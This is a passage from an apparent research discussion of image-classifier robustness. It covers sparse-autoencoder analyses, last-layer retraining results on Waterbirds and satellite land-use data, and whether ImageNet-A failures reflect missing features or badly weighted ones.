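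Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found autoencoder entries in an aircraft classifier that matched recognisable parts of planes, but also some that mixed several patterns, and could locate them only coarsely. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that strengthening active entries in CLIP, instead of removing them, can lower accuracy when the autoencoder reconstructs the test images poorly. That could be a problem on ImageNet-A, whose photographs differ from the ones researchers usually train autoencoders on.

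### From Waterbirds to ImageNet-A

Last-layer retraining works so well on Waterbirds partly because the network has already learned features of birds from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a network learns features.

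Satellite photographs are a harder test because a network learns little about them from ImageNet. On a collection with 62 types of land use and building, the best network that Izmailov and colleagues tried reached 50.6% accuracy in its worst region after last-layer retraining. This beat the previous record of 47.6%, but the network still misclassified about half of the pictures from that region.

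The small benchmarks also have one known cue, which researchers can balance by counting photographs. ImageNet-A combines small objects, odd poses and many cues that nobody has labelled. Even with a balanced set, putting new weights on the frozen features could help only where those features already respond to the object. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on most of ImageNet-A, it still failed on nearly all the remaining photographs. This result fits a network that lacks the needed features better than one that has them but gives them too little weight.

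A more direct test would use a network that wasn't used in the filtering. Researchers could freeze it, fit a new last layer to its features for some cropped ImageNet-A photographs, and measure its accuracy on others. A large gain would mean the network had useful features but weighted them badly. A small gain would be harder to interpret, because 30 photographs per class may be too few to find the right weights for 2,048 features.

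Izmailov and colleagues also compared many networks, and their results suggest that better features come mainly from the choice of network and its pretraining. These mattered far more than the training methods designed to resist misleading cues. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite pictures, the networks with the highest ordinary accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.
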